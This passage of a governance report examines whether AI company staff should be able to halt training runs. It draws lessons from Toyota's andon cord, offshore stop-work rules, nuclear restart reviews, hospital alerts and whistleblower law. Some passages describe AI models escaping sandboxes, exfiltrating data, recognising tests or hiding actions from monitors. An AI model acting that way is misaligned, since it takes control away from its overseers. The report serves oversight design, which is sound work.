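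Amodei rejects a halt partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Trump's refusal makes a joint pause much harder, because companies may need the government's help to coordinate without breaking antitrust law. In November, Amodei nevertheless welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such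 a hotline could carry the warning that a coordinated pause depends on, but it would not oblige either country to pause.

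## How do industries that let anyone stop work arrange it?

Toyota's car factories, offshore oil platforms in the United States, nuclear power plants and a hospital in Seattle all let one person halt work or set off an immediate review. Short stops disrupt work least, and these industries have spent decades learning which stops can be short. They differ most in what has to happen before work resumes. A Toyota team leader can cancel a stop within seconds, while nuclear plant staff must find out why the reactor shut down before they restart it. None of the four requires a wide vote for an ordinary restart.

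### Toyota's andon cord

In 1924 Sakichi Toyoda, whose family went on to found the car company, completed a loom that stopped itself when it detected certain faults, so one person could watch several looms. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) traces the principle behind the andon cord to this loom. On an assembly line, workers detect most of the faults. Toyota UK's *Andon* explains that the company treats every worker as an expert in their own job and lets any of them stop the line over a threat to quality.

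Pulling the cord does not stop the line straight away, however. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, describes what happens:

1. A worker notices a problem and pulls the cord.
2. An alarm sounds and a yellow light shows where the problem is. The line keeps moving.
3. The team leader hurries over, and the two of them try to fix the problem. They have between 5 and 30 seconds, until the line reaches its next "fixed position", the end of one complete work cycle.
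4. If they succeed in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops.
5. If they don't, the line stops at the fixed position while they finish the repair.

Toyota's 1992 booklet on its production system gives two reasons for the delay before the line stops, according to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem, and it keeps the workstations in step if the line stops. Workers interrupted halfway through a task are also more likely to make new mistakes.

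When a pull does stop the line, it stops only part of it. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, the line is divided into segments with at most about ten minutes' worth of cars between them, so the next segment can keep working while the first is stopped. Restarting still takes some effort because the workers have to get back into step with each other.

Toyota's restart is therefore quick and local. The worker and the team leader fix the problem, and none of these accounts mentions the restart needing approval from outside the team. The cord is good evidence that a company can let anyone stop work and still produce a great deal, but it doesn't support the other half of the proposal, that many people should agree before work resumes.

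Stopping is the default when a team leader reaches the workstation but can't solve the problem, and the leader has to let the production line stop. Under the same rule, acknowledging the alert would not have been enough to keep OpenAI's run of 20 September 2026 going.

### How often workers pull the cord

Published counts of andon cord pulls at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, differ widely. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report from the plant, gives 2,000 a week. Miller, in *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, cites the plant's virtual tour for 5,000 a day, when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. That is two and a half pulls per vehicle, whereas the BBC's figure would be one pull for every five vehicles at the same output over a five-day week. The BBC may have counted only the pulls that stopped the line, or only some of the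 lines, but its report doesn't explain the number.

Counts of actual stops are harder to find, and Miller says he has none. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a visit to a factory in Japan with one team leader for every eight workers. Workers pulled the cord almost constantly, but the visitor saw the line stop only once. This was only one visit, but it fits the plant's description of the cord, which Miller quotes, as "more of an alert system" than a line stop.

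The cord can work at this rate only if someone always responds. Liker and Meier advise factories to have a stable process and enough team leaders to respond before they let workers stop the line. Lean Blog describes hospitals that introduced a "stop the line" system and sent the calls to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. An AI company that gave every employee the right to stop work would face the same problem at night and at weekends. It would need people on call who could read the logs, which is a bigger commitment than adding a stop button.

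Toyota's 1992 booklet describes the rope, lamps and signboard but barely covers how to protect the worker who pulls the rope. The downside for the worker is immediate, as Lean Blog points out. A lamp lights up with their workstation number, and a supervisor walks over. A defect they let through may never be traced to them. The worker's protection depends mainly on how the supervisor reacts, especially to a second false alarm in a row. Workers at a Ford plant with similar cords pulled them only twice a week.

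### Stop-work authority offshore and at government sites

US regulations for offshore drilling create a more formal right to stop work, called stop-work authority. Under 30 CFR 250.1930, which covers oil and gas facilities in federal waters, everyone on a facility has the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and anyone they tell to stop must do so immediately (text reproduced by CustomsMobile, 2013).

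One person can decide to restart work. Each facility has someone with "ultimate work authority", the final say over its operations. According to OSHAcademy, a provider of safety training, work may resume when that person determines that the danger does not exist or no longer exists. They should record the decision in writing as soon as practicable, which can be after the restart. The record is a modest check, since investigators can later see who decided and when. But nobody else has to agree to the restart, and the person with the final say over a platform presumably also cares about keeping it productive.

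The evidence threshold for stopping is higher in offshore drilling than at Toyota. A Toyota worker can pull the cord because they have fallen behind or need a hand, while a drilling worker can stop work only for an imminent danger. The hypothetical engineer on night duty, who put the chance that a model had escaped at 30%, might not qualify under the drilling wording because she couldn't point to any harm about to happen on the spot. A stop right copied directly from offshore drilling could therefore exclude the warnings that matter most at an AI company.

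Employers must also tell workers about their right to stop work by including it in every job safety analysis (the written review of a task's hazards), teaching it to all new personnel and reviewing it in safety meetings. This makes it hard for a manager to claim that nobody knew who was allowed to stop the job, whether or not it changes behaviour.

Workers at US Department of Energy sites, which include the nuclear weapons laboratories, have a similar right under the regulation 10 CFR 851. They may stop work when they discover imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards, and their employers may not retaliate. They must use the right responsibly and follow their site's procedures. The regulation separately lets workers decline a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them when there isn't time to address the hazard through the usual procedures.

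A worker who declines a task protects mainly themselves, and the employer can give the job to somebody else. Similarly, if a researcher at an AI company refuses to launch a risky run, a colleague may launch it an hour later, and only a right to stop the work itself prevents that.

### Shutting down a nuclear reactor

An operator in the control room of a nuclear plant can shut the reactor down by hand, and sensors can also trigger a shutdown automatically. In this shutdown, called a trip or a scram, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Restarting the reactor requires a formal review, and the modern form of that review grew out of two failures at the Salem plant in New Jersey.

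The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Supplement 1 to Generic Letter 83-28* (1992) dates the failures to 22 and 25 February 1983. On both days the reactor should have shut down automatically but didn't. According to a later NRC document, an operator shut it down by hand on the first day at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Because the reactor had shut down, the staff didn't realise that the automatic system had failed, and they started the reactor up again. Three days later the system failed again, and an operator had to step in.

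A reactor that fails to shut down can rupture its cooling system and melt its core, according to NRC's *Issue 75*. The commission opened an inquiry into the Salem plant's shutdown failures on 28 February. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) covered the equipment, the operators' procedures and training, and the plant's management, including how it reviewed its own shutdowns. Salem was still waiting to restart on 29 March, the date of the report, 32 days after the second failure. The commissioners themselves examined the events before they allowed the restart, according to NRC correspondence from the time.

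In July the commission extended the lesson to every company with a reactor in operation or under construction, through NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), known as Generic Letter 83-28. An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down. Companies needed a programme to ensure that the causes of an unplanned shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". They had to report under oath, within 120 days, how far they already met this standard.

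The letter's enclosure asked each company to state who would do the review and what criteria the reactor had to meet to restart. If the staff couldn't identify the cause, they were to consult a competent group, such as the plant's review committee, before authorising a restart. A small number of people may therefore be enough after an ordinary shutdown with a clear cause, but more become involved when the cause is unclear. After Salem, the regulator decided whether the reactor could restart.

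Nuclear practice is the closest match to the full proposal, because one person can stop the reactor in seconds and restarting takes much more. But the extra requirement for restarting is mostly a higher standard of evidence. Suppose all five members of the launch committee in the night-duty case agreed that the messages probably came from a logging fault. Under a rule that counts votes, the run could restart. Under the nuclear standard, it would stay stopped until somebody found out what the messages were, or at least until a review group had considered why nobody could.

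Salem also shows why the review has to cover the shutdown equipment as well as the original problem. After an incident like OpenAI's on 20 September, a company could easily investigate how the model reached an outside chatbot but not why the run hadn't stopped automatically. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training, but its evidence for restarting did not show that it fully understood the problem.

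Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids nuclear companies to punish employees for raising safety concerns with the company or the commission. An operator who trips a reactor without good reason can still expect hard questions, because reviewers will examine the trip itself.

### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Managers from the Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle copied the idea from Toyota. On a trip to Japan, Cathie Furman, the hospital's senior vice-president for quality, saw a worker stop the line and people run over to help. She thought that in a hospital, somebody would have yelled at a nurse who did the same. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter in a book about the hospital, describes how the managers built their own version, the patient safety alert.

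They worried that mistakes in medicine were so common that, as Furman put it, "we would never get the line started again." Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, insisted on going ahead. He also decided that an executive, not a supervisor, would answer each alert, and asked the executive committee to promise to drop whatever they were doing to respond. This costs more than Toyota's response and is probably slower, but it brings in someone senior enough to order changes in other departments.

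At first the hospital accepted alerts only for events that had harmed a patient or nearly done so, and people argued over what counted. One doctor asked whether an infection after surgery on a dirty wound needed an alert, since such an infection was bound to happen. If the executive handling an alert disagreed with the person who had raised it, the question went to Furman, and if she was unsure, to Kaplan. Overruling an alert took at least two senior people and sometimes three. Of the four arrangements, this one most resembles a requirement that several people agree, although they had to agree on whether the event deserved an alert.

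The arguments took up time that staff should have spent on solving the problems. In February 2005 the hospital dropped the requirement that an event be significant and accepted any concern about a patient's safety or wellbeing. It sorted the alerts by severity instead:

- Red alerts, about 1% of the total, cover threats to life and other serious harm, as well as disruptive behaviour by staff or patients.
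- Orange alerts, about 8%, are less severe but often involve several departments.
- Yellow alerts, the remaining 91%, cover everything from an out-of-date tuna sandwich to slow lifts that delay treatment.

Lowering the evidence threshold made the system faster, because nobody had to decide whether an event was serious enough before dealing with it. If an AI company's employees must first show that a model's odd behaviour is dangerous, they may spend the hours when acting would help most arguing about what counts as dangerous.

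The hospital received its 50,000th alert in September 2014, and by the end of that year it was averaging 879 a month, against a target of 1,000, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If the earlier shares still held, those 879 would include about nine red alerts, 70 orange and 800 yellow. The managers' fear of paralysis seems to have been misplaced, though largely because so few alerts were severe. Suspending treatment for a full investigation 879 times a month would be much more disruptive.

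Staff at Virginia Mason have a duty as well as a right to use its alert system. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) explains that anyone who sees a dangerous situation must report it immediately. This duty may make speaking up easier, because a nurse who challenges a doctor can say she had no choice.

In the system's early years, one nurse refused to start a patient's chemotherapy because two required tests were missing. The doctor ordered her to begin, so she phoned the chief of cancer services, who told the doctor the nurse was right. The doctor then phoned the nurse and verbally abused her. When she reported this too, the chief called an alert on the doctor, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person. The hospital treated the retaliation as a safety problem in its own right, which is stronger protection than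 a written promise.

### The four arrangements compared

| | Toyota | US offshore drilling | Nuclear plant | Virginia Mason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop | Any worker | Anyone on the facility, if danger is imminent | The operator, or an automatic system | Any employee, who also has a duty to report danger |
| How much stops | One segment of the line, if the problem isn't solved in time | The dangerous job | The whole reactor | The treatment or process concerned |
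| Who restarts | The worker and team leader | One person with ultimate work authority | The plant, after a formal review; at Salem, the regulator had to approve | The executive handling the alert; in the early years, overruling one took two or three senior people |
| How long it takes | Often no stop at all | Until the danger has gone | Until staff understand the cause; more than a month at Salem | An executive responds at once; the rest depends on the problem |
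| What protects the person who stopped | A helpful supervisor | A ban on reprisals | A ban on punishing people who raise safety concerns | Executives' public support; alerts against abusive colleagues |

Restart rules get stricter as the harm from a mistaken restart grows. If a Toyota team restarts too soon, a faulty car moves on to the next workstation, where somebody may still catch the fault. If a nuclear plant restarts with a broken shutdown system, the next fault could melt the core. An AI company therefore shouldn't use one restart rule for all its work. A stopped experiment on a small model could restart as easily as a car line, while a run that had escaped its sandbox would need something like the nuclear review.

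Offshore drilling is the exception, because one person decides on the restart even though a mistake can kill people and pollute a long stretch of coast. One possible reason is that workers can often see that a gas leak has stopped or a guard rail is fixed. Another is that the regulation covers a very wide range of jobs, and a formal review after every minor stop would discourage people from stopping work.

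### Where an AI training run is different

Toyota can let the line run on for a few seconds because a loose seatbelt gets no worse in that time. An AI agent with an internet connection might copy data to another computer in those seconds. For some worries about a training run, such as a suspected fault in the data, engineers could still wait for the next checkpoint, as Toyota waits for the line to reach a fixed position, but they should not wait if they suspect an escape.

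In a car factory or a hospital, the person nearest to a danger can often see it. Schifferes describes a worker in Kentucky, Laura Wilshire, who pulled the cord because something was wrong with a seatbelt fitting. Her five teammates gathered round, soon saw why it wasn't screwed in properly and fixed it. Giving every worker the right to stop the line makes sense because each knows something the managers don't. The person nearest to an AI run may know very little about what the model is doing, especially if it can recognise tests or hide actions from monitors. The right to stop a run is much less useful to employees who can't see the logs, so an AI company would have to give more people access to them, which would weaken security somewhat.

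AI training also has no settled standard of normal behaviour. Lean Blog's account of Toyota's process starts with defining normal conditions, because nobody can detect a departure from them otherwise. A seatbelt fitting has a specification, and a reactor has limits on pressure and temperature that trigger a shutdown. Researchers, however, train a new model partly to find out what it will do, and much of what surprises them is harmless. Virginia Mason had a milder version of this problem, since doctors couldn't agree on what an error was, and dealt with it by accepting nearly every report. That approach works for a training run if the first response to an alert is small, such as having somebody read the logs or pausing one job for an hour.

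Serious alarms at AI companies are also rare, which makes responding to them hard to practise. Toyota's team leaders answer calls all day, and after 50,000 alerts a hospital knows roughly how many will turn out to be red. OpenAI made only a handful of major pauses in 2026, each with a different cause. When a serious alarm comes, the staff on call may be facing their first real emergency, as some perhaps were on 20 September.

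Nuclear plants have a similar shortage of serious failures, and the regulator made up for it by sharing lessons from one plant with the others. Within five months of Salem, it had ordered every US company running a reactor to check for the same weaknesses. AI companies could do some of this themselves by publishing detailed accounts of their failures and rehearsing both their own and one another's. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident tested whether its monitors would raise the alarm. A staff rehearsal would also test whether someone who gets an ambiguous alert at two in the morning actually stops the run.

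## Do people use a right to stop when they have it?

People often don't use a right to stop. Airline pilots may abandon a landing at any moment, and company rules normally require them to do so if the aircraft is badly placed, but in that situation they land anyway about 97% of the time. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop work on the night it exploded, but the work continued. People stop more readily where stopping is routine and somebody else is ready to take over the problem. Employees of AI companies have extra reasons to hesitate, because they may own valuable shares and have promised to keep secrets. US law also does more to protect people who report a danger than people who halt the work.

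### Landings that pilots should abandon

In a go-around, a pilot abandons a landing, adds power, climbs away and tries again. Most airlines require one if the approach is "unstable" below a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft is too fast, is sinking too quickly or has not yet lowered its wheels.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, estimates that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that 95% to 97% of those crews land anyway instead of abandoning the landing and climbing away, which is called a go-around. The foundation also studied 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway, and concluded that a go-around could have prevented 83% of them.

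To find out why crews continue unstable approaches, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide. About half had recently both continued one and abandoned a landing. The researchers randomly chose which of the two events each of these pilots would describe, so that the answers would reflect the situation more than the type of pilot.

The largest difference was in how dangerous the approach had seemed. When asked how risky or unmanageable it was on a six-point scale, pilots who abandoned the landing rated it 4.2, and those who carried on rated it 2.4. Pilots who carried on were no more tired and just as willing in general to challenge a colleague, but they felt slightly more pressure from their peers to land. Fear of punishment explains very little, since only 4% of them said their company reprimanded pilots for go-arounds, while 45% said it reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach.

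Whether someone speaks up seems to matter a great deal. Among pilots who abandoned the landing, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued. More than half of the pilots who continued had not discussed abandoning the landing at all.

Pilots also learn from experience to ignore the rule. Most of those who carried on described a fairly normal landing, and many thought their company's criteria were unrealistic. Each safe landing makes the next unstable approach look more acceptable, a process that sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Yet the same pilots tended to agree afterwards that they should not have carried on.

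These are pilots' own recollections, and a pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less dangerous than it was. The low rate of go-arounds is also partly sensible, since crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. However, the survey did not separate mildly unstable approaches from very dangerous ones, so the 97% includes the worst approaches as well as the harmless ones.

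Managers knew little about the problem. Of the 128 airline managers in a parallel survey, only 34 would estimate how often crews across the industry followed the rule. Their average answer was 20%, about seven times the true figure. Few managers responded to the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than the rest. An AI company that grants a right to stop could also overestimate how often people use it if it counts only the stops. It would also need to count the alerts after which someone could have stopped the work but didn't.

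### The Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether cement had sealed the well. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and checked whether it rose again, which would suggest that oil or gas was leaking in. It rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch.

According to the national commission that investigated the disaster, an experienced member of the drilling crew attributed the reading to a harmless "bladder effect". A BP manager on the rig still had doubts and wanted another test, on a different pipe. That test looked normal, so they accepted it, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. Less than two hours later the well blew out, and 11 people died.

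BP and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, both had policies that let anyone stop unsafe work. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that the crew's failure to stop after several warnings contributed to the blowout. The job was more than a month behind schedule. In a survey of Transocean workers a few weeks earlier, about 46% thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

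Schedule pressure and fear may both have played a part, but the crew discussed the warning and settled on an explanation that let the work continue. The manager had doubts and asked for another test, but he could have stopped the job until somebody explained the reading. Company policy already gave the crew the right to stop work, although the offshore stop-work regulation came only in 2013. A rule that work stops whenever a safety test gives an unexplained result would have helped them more.

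### Why workers carry on

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reviews earlier research on stopping unsafe jobs. Studies of construction accidents count a worker's decision to continue after noticing an unsafe condition among the root causes. In focus groups, workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry said they didn't stop jobs because they feared how others would respond, disagreed about the risk, doubted that anyone would believe them, or worried about keeping their jobs. Written policies helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping.

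*Stop-work authority*, a Safety+Health article for safety managers, mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. It advises employers to thank those who do. A stop-work policy can also add to workers' worries. Many companies ask employees to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, and Havinga and colleagues note that employers can use the pledge to hold a worker responsible if an accident happens.

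Companies have tried to solve the problem by training people to be more assertive. Some aviation courses made junior crew more willing to challenge their captains during exercises, but Havinga and colleagues found no evidence that the wider training programmes had improved safety. This fits the survey of pilots, in which the two groups were equally willing to challenge a colleague.

The belief that somebody else will act is harder to study on a real job, but psychologists have produced it in a laboratory. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups. When the other two people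 were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it.

The students were judging the danger partly from one another's faces, so each person's calm reassured the others. The same thing can happen on a video call when seven people look at an ambiguous log and nobody seems alarmed. Giving more people the right to stop therefore raises the chance of a stop by less than it would if each person judged independently. A company can reduce this effect by asking each person to write down an estimate of the danger before anyone speaks.

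### Crews who stop jobs every day

Havinga spent three months at a water company and rode with six repair crews, ten workers in all, as they fixed leaks and burst pipes. He counted a job as stopped if the crew did not finish it when first planned and with its usual members. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Workers who drove out alone handed over some or all of the work on almost half of their jobs.

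The workers usually stopped because another crew had better tools, the job needed more people, or it would run past the end of the shift. One worker stopped because the leak was inside a railway corridor and nobody had arranged for a lookout. These decisions made the work safer, but the workers thought of them as choices about how best to get the job done, not as safety decisions.

Stopping was easy because a worker only had to call the dispatch office and explain what the job needed. Nobody asked the worker to justify the decision, and the office sent another crew. New employees learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade. Workers were less willing to stop if they had already dug a hole in the road, if customers had no water, or if no other crew was free.

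The company's safety checklists had much less effect. All but one of the crews said some items were impossible to satisfy, but they carried on because the next crew would have faced the same conditions. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, at the railway, and the worker there did not open the list before he called.

This evidence comes from one company, and most of the stops concerned ordinary inconvenience, so it doesn't prove that the same workers would stop a job in an emergency with managers watching. But it suggests that people use a right to stop more when stopping leads to a better way of doing the work. An AI company could let an engineer move a suspicious job into a sealed environment, or pass it to an on-call team, without having to accuse anyone of running something dangerous.

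Use of a right to stop can also rise after a company or hospital changes its rules. Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004) described an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital where doctors followed the hygiene guidelines in only 62% of non-emergency insertions of a catheter into a large vein. The hospital then gave nurses a checklist and the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step. It also put all the equipment on one trolley, trained the staff, and had them ask every day whether each patient still needed the catheter.

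Catheter infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 days of catheter use in early 1998 to none in the last quarter of 2002. They also fell in a comparison unit, from 5.7 to 1.6. The hospital changed five things, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the nurses' new authority. Unlike the Deepwater Horizon crew, the nurses had a written list that showed when a doctor had skipped a step, so they did not have to win an argument about how dangerous the omission was.

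Airlines can also improve. Most airlines that track go-arounds report rates of 3% to 5%, but a couple told Blajev and Curtis privately that their crews followed the rule almost every time. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set a target, follow up every continued unstable approach without punishing the crew, and install automatic alerts. They prefer warnings that last as long as the problem, because a single warning is easy to forget. A repeating warning might have prompted an earlier stop on 20 September 2026, when OpenAI's run continued after someone had acknowledged the alert.

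### When a 1% threshold becomes 33%

A company may tell its staff to stop a run whenever they think the danger is above 1%, but the person who has to stop it also has something to lose. Suppose the engineer on night duty owns $3 million of shares that she would forfeit if the company dismissed her, and she thinks a false stop carries a 5% risk of dismissal. A false stop then costs her $150,000 on average. Suppose also that a disaster would cut the value of her shares by 20%, or $600,000, and that stopping the run would avert half of that loss. A justified stop then saves her $300,000.

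If *p* is the probability of danger and she thinks only of her own money, she should stop the run when

*p* × 300,000 > (1 − *p*) × 150,000,

which means when *p* is above 33%. She puts the danger at 30%, so she lets the run continue, even though the company's written threshold is 1%. To bring her personal threshold down to 1%, the company would have to convince her that a false stop carries only a 0.1% risk of dismissal.

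The calculation considers only money, but many engineers would stop the run out of concern for others. It also leaves out embarrassment, annoyed colleagues and slower promotion, which make stopping less attractive. A company that wants a low threshold has to reduce these deterrents as well as put the threshold in writing.

### Shares and secrets at AI companies

The $3 million in the example is plausible. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Large holdings give staff a reason to prevent a disaster, but they also make a dismissal or a delayed launch cost them more.

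In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released former employees from the promise.

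That June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about the risks of their companies' work. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

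Confidentiality doesn't have to prevent an engineer from stopping a run, because she can tell her colleagues what she saw without telling the public. Confidentiality matters more when she is unsure how to interpret the evidence and the person who could help works elsewhere, or when her managers restart the run and she wants to warn someone outside the organization.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

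At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which the company had allowed to examine the incident.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and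 found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. The leaders denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

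The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and never put this in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets from it.

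OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, saying she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. Wang said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published what it thinks the three disclosed. The dispute is about information and, the researchers believe, their campaign to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Neither side claims that any of them tried to stop a training run, so the dispute is not evidence that OpenAI punishes people for stopping work.

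OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could still make people less willing to use a right to stop. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the three as writing that the company's messages about the case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They have an interest in making this claim, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may avoid anything that resembles it, even if OpenAI had good reasons. An engineer deciding whether to stop a run might have to copy logs, message a colleague late at night or ask an outside evaluator for help, and she needs to know which of these could get her fired.

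Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with outside auditors. Anthropic has done some of this. In October it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, and it told employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as the design of its models.

*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members of Congress asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and wanted an answer by 13 November.

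### What the law protects

US law gives workers a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court heard a case about two maintenance workers at an Ohio factory. Their foreman had ordered them onto a wire screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. They refused, and the company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing.

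The court unanimously upheld the federal regulation that protected them. The regulation bars employers from punishing a worker who refuses a task when the worker reasonably believes it could cause death or serious injury, has no reasonable alternative, and doesn't have time to get the hazard fixed through the usual channels. But the court stressed that the regulation doesn't let workers make the employer correct the hazard or clear other people from the area.

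The regulation would be of little use to someone who halts a training run. A run rarely threatens the life of the engineer watching it, and the people in danger are usually somewhere else. Even if she were in danger herself, the regulation would protect her for walking away but not for switching off the run.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other requirements. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

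The protection has three limits that matter for a stop right:

- It covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but an engineer who happens to be watching the logs might not.
- It covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. An outside research group such as METR is not on the list.
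- It protects the report. If the engineer stops a run and tells her manager why, the company may not punish her for telling the manager, but the law does not mention stopping the run.

If the company dismissed her, she could argue that it did so because of her report. Once she shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the law requires the company to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The company might reply that it dismissed her for halting an expensive run without permission. That reply would be much weaker if the company had given her a written right to stop the run.

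Another California law prohibits employers from punishing a worker who refuses to take part in something illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who refused to continue a run that the framework required the company to halt might have a claim. But the law would protect only her own refusal. Unlike the offshore drilling regulation, none of these laws protects an employee who stops everyone's work.

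## Does giving many people a veto cause too many stops?

The more people who can stop a run, the more likely one of them will stop it by mistake. If 20 people can each stop a run, and each independently misreads 5% of harmless runs, 64% of harmless runs will be stopped. Requiring three people to agree prevents most of these false stops. But it may also prevent most of the justified ones, because sometimes only a few of the 20 can see the danger.

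### The most alarmed person decides

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but Austin thought it would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this story in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, the action goes ahead as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea, even if everyone else disagrees.

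In their model, *N* people all want what is best for everyone. An action has a true value, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be too high as too low. If the action is harmful, each person has some chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them does so is

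1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the harm is about as large as the typical error in one person's estimate (one standard deviation, if the errors follow a bell curve). One person then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20. The risk rises even if everyone is equally careful and well-meaning, because the person with the highest estimate decides for everyone. Similarly, in the "winner's curse", the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win the auction and pay too much.

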